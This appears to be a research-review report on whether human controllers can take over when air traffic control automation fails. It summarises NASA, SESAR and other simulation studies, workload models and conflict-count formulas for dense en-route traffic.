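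Controllers made seven operational errors under the fourth set of rules and six under the other three combined. Endsley and colleagues note that these numbers are too small to prove anything, but call the result worthy of concern. Observers rated the controllers' performance lower when pilots could deviate freely, even with an announcement, so announcing each change may not be enough. The controllers again saw no change in their own performance.

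The Jacksonville controllers reported a higher workload on two of the three measures, whereas Willems and Truitt's watchers reported a lower one, probably because their responsibilities differed. The watchers could observe the traffic without intervening, while the Jacksonville controllers still had to keep the aircraft apart, which meant guessing what the pilots intended. A supervisor who takes the job seriously and gets little explanation from the software could work harder than a controller does today.

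### Taking over one part of the job

Full automation takes over every task, but designers can also automate one task and leave the rest to the controller. In 2015, NASA's Ames Research Center ran two studies of this partial automation, each with eight retired en-route controllers who averaged about 25 years of experience. The second study tested whether controllers resolve conflicts less well when software detects them.

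NASA's researchers took the controllers out of the detection task by hiding all the traffic until the software predicted a conflict. Then the whole display came on with the two aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. Once no conflicts remained, the display went dark again. In the comparison runs, the controllers watched the traffic throughout and typed an entry whenever they spotted a conflict. The sector held up to 18 aircraft in the runs with today's traffic and up to 22 in the runs with 20% more.

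*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) counted how many conflicts the controllers resolved within 30 seconds of detection, in runs of 20 and 60 minutes. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) repeated the count for only the hour-long runs.

| Runs | Peak traffic | Resolved within 30 s when software detects | Resolved within 30 s when controller detects |
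|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 minutes | Both levels | 49% | 59% |
| 20 and 60 minutes | 18 aircraft | 46% | 56% |
| 20 and 60 minutes | 22 aircraft | 51% | 64% |
| 60 minutes only | Both levels | 51% | 53% |
| 60 minutes only | 18 aircraft | 52% | 51% |
| 60 minutes only | 22 aircraft | 49% | 59% |

Across all the runs, controllers who had found the conflict themselves more often resolved it quickly. In the hour-long runs, that advantage held only in heavier traffic. The average time in those runs was shorter when the software had found the conflict, at 45 seconds against 68, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

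The comparison is slightly unfair to both conditions. When the display came on, the aircraft labels often overlapped, and the controller might have to tidy them before doing anything else. In the comparison runs, the clock started only when the controller remembered to type the entry, which could make controllers look faster than they were. But controllers who had been following the traffic sometimes waited on purpose because a later clearance would fit better into a plan for several aircraft, which could make them look slower.

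Screen recordings showed that controllers who came to a conflict with no prior awareness of it tended to "see and fix", learning just enough to make the two aircraft safe. Conflicts with a climbing or descending aircraft took longer to solve in both conditions. Controllers resolved 36% of these within 30 seconds when the software had detected the conflict and 43% when they had detected it themselves, though there were few such cases.

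The loss of awareness was small. In the hour-long runs, controllers answered between 70% and 78% of questions about the traffic correctly, with no significant difference between the two conditions. When the software did the detecting, they took about a second longer to answer and rated their workload lower. The lower workload ratings were expected, because controllers had nothing to look at for part of each run.

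This is encouraging for the lightest fallback duty. When the software points out a conflict, a controller who starts from a dark screen can solve it about as fast as one who has been watching all along. A controller who takes over a whole sector loses the two kinds of help that made this possible, because no software highlights the urgent pair or looks for the next conflict while the controller deals with the first. "See and fix" is also a risky way to run a full sector by hand, because each quick fix can put an aircraft in the way of another.

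Claudatos analysed data from NASA's first study, which automated routine tasks but left conflict detection to the controllers. In some runs, software accepted and started handoffs and dealt with radio check-ins. In the others, controllers did this work themselves. Each run lasted an hour, with an average of about 12 aircraft at today's traffic level and 15 at the heavier level. The controllers had to mark conflicts as early as they could but not resolve them.

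Controllers missed 5% of conflicts in today's traffic and 11% in the heavier traffic when they did routine tasks manually, compared with 3% and 4% when those tasks were automated. Automating the handoffs therefore seems to have helped controllers find conflicts, especially when they were busy. Each run had only about 11 conflicts, so in the heavier traffic the eight controllers missed a total of roughly ten conflicts with manual tasks and four with automated ones.

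The detection times are harder to interpret. Controllers marked conflicts earlier in heavy traffic than in light traffic, the reverse of what Metzger and Parasuraman had found. Claudatos suggests that controllers with time to spare watched a doubtful pair of aircraft until they were certain. Claudatos also suggests that automation may have left controllers with too little to do in light traffic, and the thesis abstract reports that detection was slowest with automation in light traffic. But in the detailed results, detection was slowest in light traffic with manual routine tasks, at 247 seconds before the loss of separation, compared with 259 seconds with automation. The data give little support to the idea that automated handoffs reduced controllers' attention.

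College students showed a similar pattern in a 2007 experiment by Kaber and colleagues, which Claudatos reviews. Among the groups that had to find conflicts unaided, the students whose handoffs were automated found the most. Students are a poor guide to how well controllers perform, but here both students and controllers benefited when software took over a routine task and left them the judgement, which full automation also takes over.

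### Skills that fade over years

Loss of skill should damage comprehension and projection more than perception, because they depend more on practice. Reading an altitude from a label takes little experience, but controllers learn through practice that a heavy aircraft will climb slowly on a hot afternoon, or that two streams of traffic usually meet at a certain point. Claudatos describes research which found that expert controllers combine such knowledge with what they see to keep a mental model of the sector up to date, and that they change their way of working before a busy period. A supervisor who has lost this knowledge could see every aircraft and still fail to anticipate what was about to happen.

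The experiments can't measure this loss because all the professionals in them had learned the job by doing it. Willems and Truitt's controllers had been fully qualified for nine years on average and had worked traffic in nearly every month of the previous year, so the experiment measured how half an hour of watching affects people who regularly control traffic. Someone who has watched for five years, or has never controlled traffic by hand, might do much worse, as Bainbridge predicted.

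Long experience could also help a little. Endsley and colleagues thought controllers might develop ways to compensate as they got used to free flight, and a career supervisor might learn where the software tends to go wrong. There is little evidence for either possibility yet, but SESAR's EHRA project could provide some.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Some researchers claim more broadly that the more a system automates, the worse people cope when it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system ran properly, but they had poorer situational awareness and did worse when it failed. They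 call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They concede that hardly any of the 18 studies tested real operators in complex, realistic settings.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, think this drawback is fatal. In an exchange with another researcher, they wrote that over twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of this kind had shown little use in predicting how operators perform. They then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, with varying degrees of help from software. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures equally well at every level.

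Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, when an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher levels of automation, and that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. The last point is fair, but it also applies to NASA's eight controllers, whose awareness scores hardly changed. Another weakness is that the crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so only the first could have surprised them much.

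For air traffic control, the most important objection to Jamieson and Skraaning's result is that the failure in the nuclear simulator was a valve in the plant, while the software that helped the crew kept working. The equivalent in a sector is an aircraft that loses cabin pressure while the software keeps the other flights apart. The result is good evidence that automation need not hurt professionals in that situation, but it provides little evidence about a supervisor whose separation software has stopped.

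A study of railway signallers has the same limit, because the disruptions affected the trains and the signallers still had their software. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that signallers with the most automation had the lowest workload, even during disruptions, and the most consistent performance. Claudatos notes that only six signallers took part and that those with the most automation had the sharpest rise in workload when a disruption began.

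Wickens and colleagues accept that it is unsettled whether the lumberjack effect holds for professionals in realistic work, so it should not be treated as a law that rules out every increase in automation. The case against relying on a supervising controller does not depend on the effect, because two studies of professional controllers, by Willems and Truitt and by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), found a loss when the controllers only watched. In both studies, watching slowed responses only in the busier traffic, but full automation is meant for sectors busier than those tested.

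## How does the controller's task grow with traffic volume and complexity?

A controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector, according to *Transforming the NAS* (Erzberger, 2004). Heinz Erzberger, a NASA engineer, was arguing for the Advanced Airspace Concept, in which software would separate traffic in the US National Airspace System (NAS), allowing it to handle two or three times as many aircraft. The separation minimum alone would allow several times more en-route traffic than controllers handle, but controllers run out of time well before the airspace is full.

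Traffic records support a figure of about that size. In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch (2015) looked at each sector's daily peak aircraft count on the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of 20 US en-route centres. The median peak was 13, and about 96% of peaks were below 20. Many sectors had few flights, so Welch also estimated how many aircraft the average sector could hold, which was 17. That estimate is for an experienced team working in good conditions for a few minutes. Fifteen is therefore a fair round number for steady work, though some sectors have briefly held more than 25.

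### Why smaller sectors stop helping

When traffic outgrows a sector, managers can split it and add a team. Erzberger thought this had reached the point of diminishing returns in the busy airspace of the northeastern US. Smaller sectors leave controllers less room to turn aircraft, and every new boundary adds coordination with neighbouring sectors.

Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007) found in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* that a sector's capacity grows roughly with the square root of its volume. If one team can handle 16 aircraft in a sector, four teams that each take a quarter of it can handle about 8 each, or 32 in total. Doubling the traffic therefore takes four times the staff, and doubling it again would take 16 teams with four aircraft each.

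The FAA's planning limits also fall as sectors shrink, from 18 aircraft where flights take 12 minutes or more to cross, to 8 where they take five minutes and 5 where they take three. Welch found that conflicts take up more of the team's time in small sectors than handoffs do, although Erzberger stressed the extra coordination there.

### From aircraft to pairs

Each of N aircraft could come into conflict with any of the N − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, 30 form 435, 45 form 990 and 60 form 1,770. Increasing the number of aircraft from 15 to 60 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by almost 17.

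For a supervisor who takes over a single aircraft, the checking grows only about fourfold, from 14 possible partners to 59.

What matters more than the number of pairs is how many of them become conflicts. Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?*, write the conflict rate as the number of pairs multiplied by p, the average rate at which any one pair comes into conflict:

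conflict rate = N(N − 1)/2 × p

If p stays constant, the number of conflicts grows as fast as the number of pairs. p stays constant when extra aircraft fly unstructured routes through the same airspace at the same speeds. If the airspace grows with the traffic, p falls because any two aircraft are less likely to meet. Doubling both the aircraft and the area therefore only about doubles the conflicts.

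Separating traffic by altitude also reduces the number of aircraft pairs that could conflict. If 60 aircraft cruise at six levels, ten on each, there are 45 pairs on each level and 270 in all, instead of 1,770. Restricting the directions flown at each level reduces conflicts further, because aircraft heading roughly the same way approach each other more slowly. Hoekstra and colleagues give an example in which 100 aircraft fly on ten levels, five for eastbound flights and five for westbound, and have about one-fifteenth as many conflicts as the same traffic on a single level with no direction rule. Most of that reduction comes from spreading the aircraft out vertically.

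Layers reduce the number of conflicts, but conflicts still grow just as steeply with traffic. When aircraft are split evenly across six levels, 30 aircraft form 60 pairs at the same level and 60 aircraft form 270, so doubling the traffic still more than quadruples the pairs. Airspace today already has a rule of this kind, so the fifteenfold reduction would not be a new gain for automated airspace.

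The calculation also covers only level flight. *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) adds climbs and descents, and tests its formulas on almost three million simulated flights. Where each level allowed only a narrow range of directions, climbing and descending aircraft caused most of the conflicts. A supervisor taking over such a sector could largely ignore the cruising traffic, but would need to know where every climb and descent was due to end.

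### Measuring complexity

Twenty aircraft following one another along a route can be easier to control than twelve that climb, descend and cross. In *Dynamic Density*, Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues at NASA (1998) proposed a single measure that combines the number of aircraft in a volume of airspace with several signs of complexity, each multiplied by a weight. They tried equal weights, weights based on people's judgement and weights fitted statistically to data, and found that the fitted weights predicted controllers' activity best.

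Researchers have since tested dozens of factors. *Synergies in the Skies* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists some that would suit both human controllers and software:

- the number of flights and how they are spread through the sector
- the share of flights that follow the route network
- the number changing course or altitude
- the number close to the sector boundary
- the number of entry and exit points in use, and the distances between them.

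Other measures also account for weather and how fast aircraft are closing on each other. Prevot and Lee's measure is an aircraft count adjusted for weather, aircraft equipment, predicted losses of separation and sector size. Traffic managers can compare this count with the limits they already use.

*Relationship between Air Traffic Demand, Safety and Complexity in High-Density Airspace* reports that the researcher Gianazza argued no single measure works everywhere. Weights fitted to controllers who work 12 or 15 aircraft also may not hold for a human fallback who suddenly has to supervise 45.

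### Where the time goes

Workload models count the seconds that each kind of work takes. Welch and colleagues added up four kinds to find G, the share of the team's time that the traffic takes up:

G = background + handoffs + recurring work + conflicts

Background work is constant. Handoff work depends on how many aircraft enter and leave the sector, and recurring work depends on how many are in it. Conflict work grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft and shrinks as the sector gets larger. The sector counts as full when G reaches 80%, because controllers in earlier simulations reported that they could take no more at that point.

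Welch and colleagues chose the times for each kind of work so that the model matched peak traffic in the northeastern US. Welch fitted a later version to nearly 9,000 daily peaks from the whole country and got very different times.

| Kind of work | 2007 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Background, such as setting up displays and checking forecasts | 10% of the team's time | None at busy moments |
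| Handoffs | 15 seconds per aircraft | 3.2 seconds per aircraft |
| Recurring work, such as scanning, vectoring and spacing | 2 seconds per aircraft every 5 minutes | 17 seconds per aircraft every 10 minutes, or 24 if all are changing altitude |
| Conflicts | 50 seconds each | About 16 seconds each, at the closing speed used in 2007 |

In the 2007 version, conflicts seemed to be the largest part of the work in a busy sector. In the 2015 version, recurring work takes roughly five times as long as either conflicts or handoffs in an average sector at capacity, and conflicts dominate only in very small sectors. The later version uses far more data, but Welch inferred these figures from how many aircraft the sectors held, not from timing controllers.

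The figures below extrapolate the two versions to the traffic levels that automation is meant to allow, for a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross. The 2015 columns are calculated with every aircraft in level flight. No sector used to fit the models held more than 28 aircraft, so the lower rows are rough estimates.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Conflicts per hour (2007) | Team time needed (2007) | Team time needed (2015) | Recurring work alone (2015) |
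|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 24 | 73% | 57% | 43% |
| 30 | 435 | 94 | 198% | 134% | 85% |
| 45 | 990 | 210 | 388% | 230% | 128% |
| 60 | 1,770 | 371 | 640% | 346% | 170% |

The versions of the model differ on why the work becomes unmanageable, but in each it does so before 30 aircraft. At 60, a team would need between three and six times as much time as it has. Storms would make this worse because they squeeze traffic into less airspace and add rerouting work. *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011) extends the model to cover them.

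Even these figures overstate what the supervisor could handle, because they describe teams that already know their traffic. Someone who has just taken over would also have to build a mental picture of the traffic.

### Why automated traffic can be harder to read

A person can make sense of one sector with 20 aircraft much faster than another with the same number. Controllers often think of traffic as a few main flows that meet at known points. If 20 aircraft fly in two streams that cross once, the controller can concentrate on that crossing and on the spacing within each stream. If the same 20 aircraft fly direct routes, their paths might cross in dozens of places that change from hour to hour.

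Controllers already give many flights direct routes, and the DLR researchers note that at times no flights are using the standard route network. They also argue that free routes need not make traffic more complex, as long as the streams of traffic stay apart. If the software can keep track of every aircraft without these streams, its designers may see little reason to preserve them unless they are planning for a person to take over.

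Smaller separation margins could also make a failure harder to handle. Controllers leave room for error. In Welch's model, two aircraft are in conflict if they would pass within 7 nautical miles of each other, although the legal minimum is usually 5. Software with accurate predictions might routinely let aircraft pass 5.5 miles apart safely, but after a failure, each of those pairs would look to the supervisor like one that needed action. Conflicts in the model rise in proportion to the distance used, so a person who uses 7 miles has 40% more of them to deal with than software that uses 5.

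The software's solutions can also depend on one another. In Erzberger's design, a flight that turns to avoid another aircraft gets a complete new path back to its original route that causes no further conflicts. Pilots and controllers can request changes at the same time, but no change, even a controller's, takes effect until the software has checked it against every other flight's path. Erzberger considered this rule essential.

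The rule helps a supervisor who takes over a single aircraft, because the software checks each new clearance before it goes out. If the software has stopped, the supervisor loses this check. Turning one aircraft may then put it in the way of a second whose path the software had planned around the first one's old route, and an ordinary display would not show that the two paths were linked.

### AUTOPACE: what is left for the controller

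AUTOPACE, a European research project funded through SESAR, examined how the controller's job might change as software took over more of it. In *Assessing operational impacts of automation using functional resonance analysis method*, Ferreira and Cañas (2019) compared a 2035 scenario, where software proposes solutions and the controller chooses, with a 2050 scenario of full automation. They divided the work into 19 functions, such as deciding on a solution or taking control of an arriving flight. They traced which functions depend on others' results and how a late or poor result in one could affect the rest.

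Between the two scenarios, 11 of the 19 functions pass from the controller to software, including evaluating arriving and departing traffic, choosing solutions, issuing instructions, talking to pilots and coordinating with other controllers. The controller still watches the traffic and the system, but sees only the results of decisions, not the reasons or the rejected options. The software also works at its own pace, so the controller may be judging a solution against traffic that has already changed.

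Ferreira and Cañas then considered three failures, mostly in the 2050 scenario.

If conflict detection and resolution fails, the controller has to look at the traffic, work out a solution, check it and look again, because the aircraft have moved. As traffic becomes more complex, controllers tend to choose quick solutions over efficient ones. The quick solutions fit the wider situation less well and may soon need replacing, which adds more work.

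If the software that simplifies traffic in advance fails, controllers have to do that planning themselves, with less time before the aircraft arrive. The remaining software may also work less well, because it is designed to receive plans at a steady pace and people deliver them irregularly.

If the coordination system fails, several control positions probably lose it at the same time. Controllers might still be able to use the radio or telephone, but Ferreira and Cañas doubt that they could accept and hand over as many aircraft as the software did.

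The study maps the work by reasoning, without trials of controllers, so it can't show how often these things would happen or how many aircraft would be too many. Its most useful point is that a partial failure can be hard to contain, because a supervisor who takes over from one piece of software has to supply the others with information in the form and at the speed they need. Ferreira and Cañas therefore want each automated function to be able to keep working when connected functions fail, and to tolerate slower and less regular input from people.

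### Is well-planned traffic easier to inherit?

One counterargument is that the supervisor would inherit traffic whose conflicts good software had already solved, so a sector with 45 aircraft might contain no problem that needs immediate attention. In Erzberger's design, no aircraft should lose separation for a period of typically 10 to 20 minutes if all follow their planned paths. Crews can load those paths into their onboard computers and could keep flying them after the ground software stopped. AUTOPACE lends the argument some support, because the software that simplifies traffic in advance can keep the workload down if only conflict detection fails.

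If planning removed all conflicts, the 2007 workload model would put the limit for the sector in the table at about 36 aircraft instead of 16. The 2015 version gives a lower limit because so much of the work is recurring. Welch calculated a limit of 28 for a long, tube-shaped sector where all aircraft cruise level, with negligible conflicts and handoffs. Planning could therefore make a sector of 25 or 30 aircraft manageable for a while, but on either estimate 45 is still too many for one team.

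The benefit also depends on the supervisor knowing that the paths are free of conflict, and for how long. With a display that showed each planned path and the end of the conflict-free window, the supervisor could reasonably leave most aircraft alone. Without one, the supervisor has to search for conflicts that may not exist. Erzberger accepted that in complicated traffic a new path might occasionally be clear for only five minutes. Whether even a normal window is long enough depends on how fast a person can take over.

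New arrivals also use up the benefit. If a sector holds 60 aircraft and each takes 20 minutes to cross it, three enter every minute, and each forms a new pair with every aircraft already there. Within five minutes, 15 aircraft have arrived, as many as Erzberger thought a controller could monitor in total. Unless someone stops or slows the flow into the sector, the supervisor is soon handling traffic that the software never finished planning.

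## What happened when controllers supervised two to three times normal traffic in simulations?

Workload models suggest that no team could control 45 aircraft in one sector by hand. Between 2007 and 2012, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California had controllers supervise simulated sectors that full, while software did most of the work of keeping aircraft apart. These simulations are the closest test so far of a person supervising traffic beyond manual capacity. They went fairly well, but the software kept running throughout.

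### The 2010 control room

The main study, described by Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011) in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, ran over four afternoons in early 2010. It used two control rooms, each with four high-altitude sectors modelled on neighbouring parts of the Kansas City and Indianapolis centres. One controller worked each sector, without a radar associate. Six participants were active FAA front-line managers who were still current on the radar position, and the rest were recently retired. All had three days of training.

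Each run lasted three hours because the researchers wanted to see shift changes, boredom and fatigue, which shorter simulations miss. Controllers worked for an hour, briefed their relief, took a half-hour break and came back for another hour.

Two of the runs had 2,216 aircraft and two had 3,060. The heavier runs also had more demanding metering (delivering arrivals to set points at scheduled times). Storms grew during half of one lighter run and half of one heavier run, and faded during half of each of the other two. At their worst, they covered 27% of a sector.

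The FAA limited these sectors to 18 aircraft at a time. The simulated sectors averaged 19 or 20 aircraft in the first hour and between 21 and 29 in the later hours. The average over the whole study was about 24, a third above the limit. Some of the Kansas City sectors held 40 to 50 aircraft for sustained periods, and the highest count in any sector was 62. Controllers therefore faced two to three times the limit for only part of the afternoon.

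### Management by exception

Under management by exception, a person deals only with the cases the software flags. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment* (Homola, Martin and colleagues) describes how this worked in the 2010 study. The software detected conflicts, resolved most of them, handed flights from sector to sector and switched pilots to the next frequency. The controllers steered flights around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and solved the conflicts the software passed to them.

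When more than three minutes remained before a predicted loss of separation, the software looked for a complete new path that would bring the aircraft back to its route. With less time than that, a crew could not receive, review and load a new path, so the software used a simple turn.

| Time before predicted loss | What the software did | What the controller saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 3 minutes (strategic) | Looked for a new path and sent it to the aircraft if the change was small enough | Could follow progress in a list of conflicts, and had to act if the entry turned yellow; from 5 minutes, the aircraft symbols turned yellow too |
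| Under 3 minutes (tactical) | Worked out a turn for one or both aircraft and sent it at 2 minutes | Saw both aircraft in red, with full labels showing the planned turn |
| After the turn | Left the aircraft flying on its new heading | Planned a path back to the original route and sent it |

The software handed a conflict back to the controller if the solution required a turn of more than 60 degrees, an altitude change of 2,200 feet or more, or a speed change of more than 50 knots. The controller could then ask for an automated solution and edit it, draw a different path on the screen and see at once whether it was clear, or talk to the pilot.

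This is the lightest fallback duty, performed in close to ideal conditions. The controller knew which two aircraft were involved and usually had several minutes to respond, while the software checked every proposed solution and managed all the other aircraft.

The controllers sent 5,059 of the study's 7,296 clearances, close to one a minute in each sector. Only 393 of those 5,059, about four an hour per sector, were purely to avoid a conflict. The largest group, 2,031, kept arrivals on schedule, and most of the rest steered aircraft around weather or repaired routes. The controllers were therefore much busier than someone who only watches, so the study is a weak test of how hours of pure supervision would affect a controller.

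### Why most aircraft lost their labels

On today's en-route display, every aircraft in the controller's sector has a full data block, a label with details such as its callsign, assigned altitude and speed. Homola and colleagues note that reading and handling these labels helps controllers build and maintain situational awareness. But with two or three times the traffic, the labels would have filled the screen, and controllers would have spent much of their time moving labels that overlapped.

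NASA therefore reduced each aircraft's normal label to its current altitude and whether it was climbing or descending. A full label appeared when the aircraft was in a short-term conflict or when the controller opened it. In *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, Prevot, Mercer and colleagues compare the same traffic on both displays and argue that nobody could have kept track of each aircraft on the old one.

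The new display still showed each aircraft's position and altitude, so it kept much of the information controllers need for perception. It removed more of what they need for comprehension, including the assigned altitude, where a climb or descent will end. The researchers measured workload and asked the controllers whether they found the operation acceptable, but did not test how much they knew about individual aircraft, so nobody knows how much the shorter labels reduced their awareness.

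That drawback may be acceptable while the software is running. If the software stopped, the supervisor would need the missing details for every aircraft, and the callsign before speaking to any pilot. Opening 50 full labels would bring back the clutter that NASA had removed. In NASA's later dark-display experiments, overlapping labels sometimes slowed controllers even with no more than 22 aircraft.

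The researchers asked participants how easy it would have been to tell that a conflict was imminent without the software. The average answer was 1.44 out of 5, or "almost impossible". The participants had not tried this, but they had just spent four afternoons working with this traffic.

### Where separation failed

The researchers wrote 1,450 losses of separation into the traffic that would have happened without intervention. Only 42 losses occurred, equal to about 3% of that number. That is a good result for a prototype in deliberately difficult traffic, but far from good enough for real flights. In 34 of the 42 cases, the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other, all in 12 hours of simulated work across eight sectors. For comparison, the FAA recorded 681 of the more serious controller errors nationwide in 2005, according to Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated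 separation assurance at varying traffic levels*.

Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of each loss and allowed for more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
|---|---|
| Software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
| An emergency turn led to a further conflict | 24% |
| The path-planning tools produced an inadequate solution | 19% |
| Controller and software issued solutions that clashed | 12% |
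| Controller made an error | 12% |
| Simulation pilot made a mistake | 5% |

Homola and colleagues found that the software had detected none of the 42 more than three minutes ahead. A controller who relied on it to flag exceptions would have had less than three minutes' notice in some cases and none in the others. Management by exception worked well for problems the software recognised early, but nearly all the danger came from those it recognised late or not at all.

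With software detecting conflicts, the number of aircraft in a sector seemed to make little difference to safety. Sectors held an average of 27 aircraft in the ten minutes before a loss of separation, compared with 24 overall. This is the strongest result in favour of automation.

Shift changes may have contributed. Thirteen of the losses, about 31%, fell within the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's hour. Those minutes make up 22% of the hour, so about nine losses would be expected there by chance. The difference is too small to prove much, but it would not be surprising if controllers who had just sat down were less sure of the traffic, even after a briefing and with the software working.

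### The trouble with climbs and descents

Climbing and descending aircraft caused most of the difficulty, because software predicts level flight much better than it predicts how fast a particular aircraft will climb or exactly when it will start to descend. Three-quarters of the conflicts the software detected early were between two level aircraft, but 63% of those it detected with less than three minutes left involved a climb or descent. Most of the losses of separation did too. Prevot and colleagues counted 33 of the 42, and Homola and colleagues put the share at 69%.

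Prevot and colleagues describe a typical case. An airliner started its descent earlier than expected and cut across the paths of two others at different altitudes. The software issued left turns to the descending aircraft and one of the others. The turns may have prevented a loss of separation, but they left two aircraft without a route in a crowded sector.

The controllers had little chance to anticipate such cases. Every flight already had permission to climb and descend along its planned profile, so a descent could begin without the controller's approval or knowledge. Controllers who had found their workload light most often wanted to take back the task of approving climbs and descents (13 of 17 responses), followed by solving short-term conflicts (eight).

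The controllers had good reason to want to handle short-term conflicts themselves. The software sent 508 emergency turns, and in 22 of the 42 losses of separation, such a turn caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Late detection was often the cause, because aircraft that were closer together needed sharper turns. The controllers also complained that the software kept acting after they had stepped in. One said he or she had stopped an aircraft's descent to keep it clear of crossing traffic, but the software turned the crossing traffic anyway. Once an aircraft had turned off its route, the software could check only five minutes straight ahead, so one turn sometimes led to a chain of further conflicts.

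The controllers could not switch this function off. The underlying design allowed them to, but NASA deliberately left that option out of the experiment. Even when a controller takes over one pair of aircraft, control therefore needs to be handed over clearly, or the controller and the software may both solve the same conflict in incompatible ways.

NASA planned fixes based on these complaints. The team built an altitude menu that shows which levels are free of conflict, and a function that finds a clear path back to the route for an aircraft that has been turned off it.

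### Boredom and overload in the same afternoon

The controllers' workload depended much more on storms and metering than on the number of aircraft. In every run, workload ratings were lowest in the hour without storms, even when the sectors were full. Controllers called the work "dull and boring" and said they "never had to step in" after hours with light metering and no bad weather, but called it "pretty intense" after stormy hours with heavy metering. Ratings also stayed high for a while after the storms had gone.

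Both extremes are bad times for the software to fail. A controller might have paid little attention to the traffic for some time during the quiet hours, and controllers had hardly any spare capacity during the stormy ones.

Heavier traffic affected the work left to controllers more than it affected separation. Controllers rerouted flights around storms, using a tool to plan and check each route. When storms were growing, aircraft in the lighter traffic spent 29% as many minutes in bad weather as they would have without any rerouting. In the heavier traffic, the figure was 49%. The forecast left out storm growth in both cases, and Prevot and colleagues attributed the worse result to complexity and workload. A supervisor who has spare time in normal conditions may still have too little when the weather worsens.

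Efficiency hardly suffered. Flights travelled less than one extra nautical mile on average, and arrivals reached their scheduled points six to eight seconds late.

The controllers rated the acceptability of their role at 4.33 out of 5. Their ratings of the operation itself were more mixed. On a ten-point scale, they fell from 7.15 after the first hour to 6.56 after the third, when a quarter of the responses were in the "uncontrollable" category. People can like how work is divided and still be unable to cope with it during some hours. The acceptability rating is therefore not enough to show that the role is safe, and it covers only the supervision of software that worked.

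In 16 of 18 answers, participants said that controllers should be responsible for a conflict once they intervene; the other two answers were blank. The comments were more cautious, with one participant calling it "a VERY grey area" if the software leaves the controller only a minute or two. None of the 42 losses came with more than three minutes' warning, so that grey area covers a large share of the cases in which responsibility would matter.

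### What happened when controllers had less help

An earlier NASA trial comes closer to showing how people manage such traffic themselves. In August 2007, four retired controllers and five people with some knowledge of aviation resolved conflicts among about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft in two combined sectors (Homola et al., 2008). The trial compared manual runs, in which participants devised every solution, with interactive runs, in which they could ask the software for suggestions, and automated runs, in which the software worked alone.

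The first of these was only partly manual, because the software still detected every conflict, listed them in order of urgency and checked each new path as the participant drew it. Participants sent clearances by data link and had no handoffs, radio calls or other duties. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and the table gives the average number of losses of separation per run.

| Aircraft in the two sectors | Manual | Interactive | Automated |
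|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (today's level) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.5 |

With 90 aircraft, participants working manually had almost one loss of separation a minute. The two scenarios at that level contained 61 and 73 conflicts, so there were about four losses for every ten conflicts, although some losses probably came from new conflicts that the participants' solutions had created. The difference between manual and interactive work was statistically significant at both 60 and 90 aircraft. The automated system ran each scenario only once, which is too few runs for a statistical comparison.

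The true manual result was probably worse than the averages. Homola had told participants that they could leave a run if they felt overwhelmed, and participants did so four times, always in manual runs with 90 aircraft. One of the retired controllers gave up on both attempts, so the averages exclude that person.

As in a whole-sector takeover, participants became responsible for all the aircraft at once, at the start of the run. Unlike a real supervisor, they knew what was coming and had a perfect list of conflicts, which made the task easier. But each person also had to cover two sectors, and the traffic was full of conflicts that good software would mostly have solved before it failed. Fewer than half of the participants had been controllers. The figure of 28 does show that a working conflict detector is not enough to make such traffic manageable by hand, but because of these differences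 it is not a forecast of what would happen after a failure.

NASA's August 2012 follow-up supports the same conclusion at lower traffic levels. In *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, Mercer, Homola and colleagues tested four stages of automation in five sectors of the Cleveland centre's airspace, with current and recently retired FAA front-line managers at the radar positions. In the first three stages, controllers were responsible for separation, and their tools improved with each stage. In the fourth, the software detected conflicts and resolved them itself unless the solution was too drastic.

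| Stage | Aircraft allowed per sector | Who kept aircraft apart |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | Controller, with a conflict probe |
| Minimum | 22 | Controller, with tools to test new paths |
| Moderate | 27 | Controller, with suggested solutions on request |
| Maximum | 36 | Mainly software, with the controller handling exceptions |

Fifteen of the study's 25 losses of separation occurred in the third stage. The fourth stage had twice the traffic of the first but no more losses, and controllers rated their workload lowest there. Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) found in *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools into NextGen* that the third stage did not follow the expected trend in workload, awareness and acceptability. In that stage, 40% of the acceptability scores included a judgement that the operation was unsafe.

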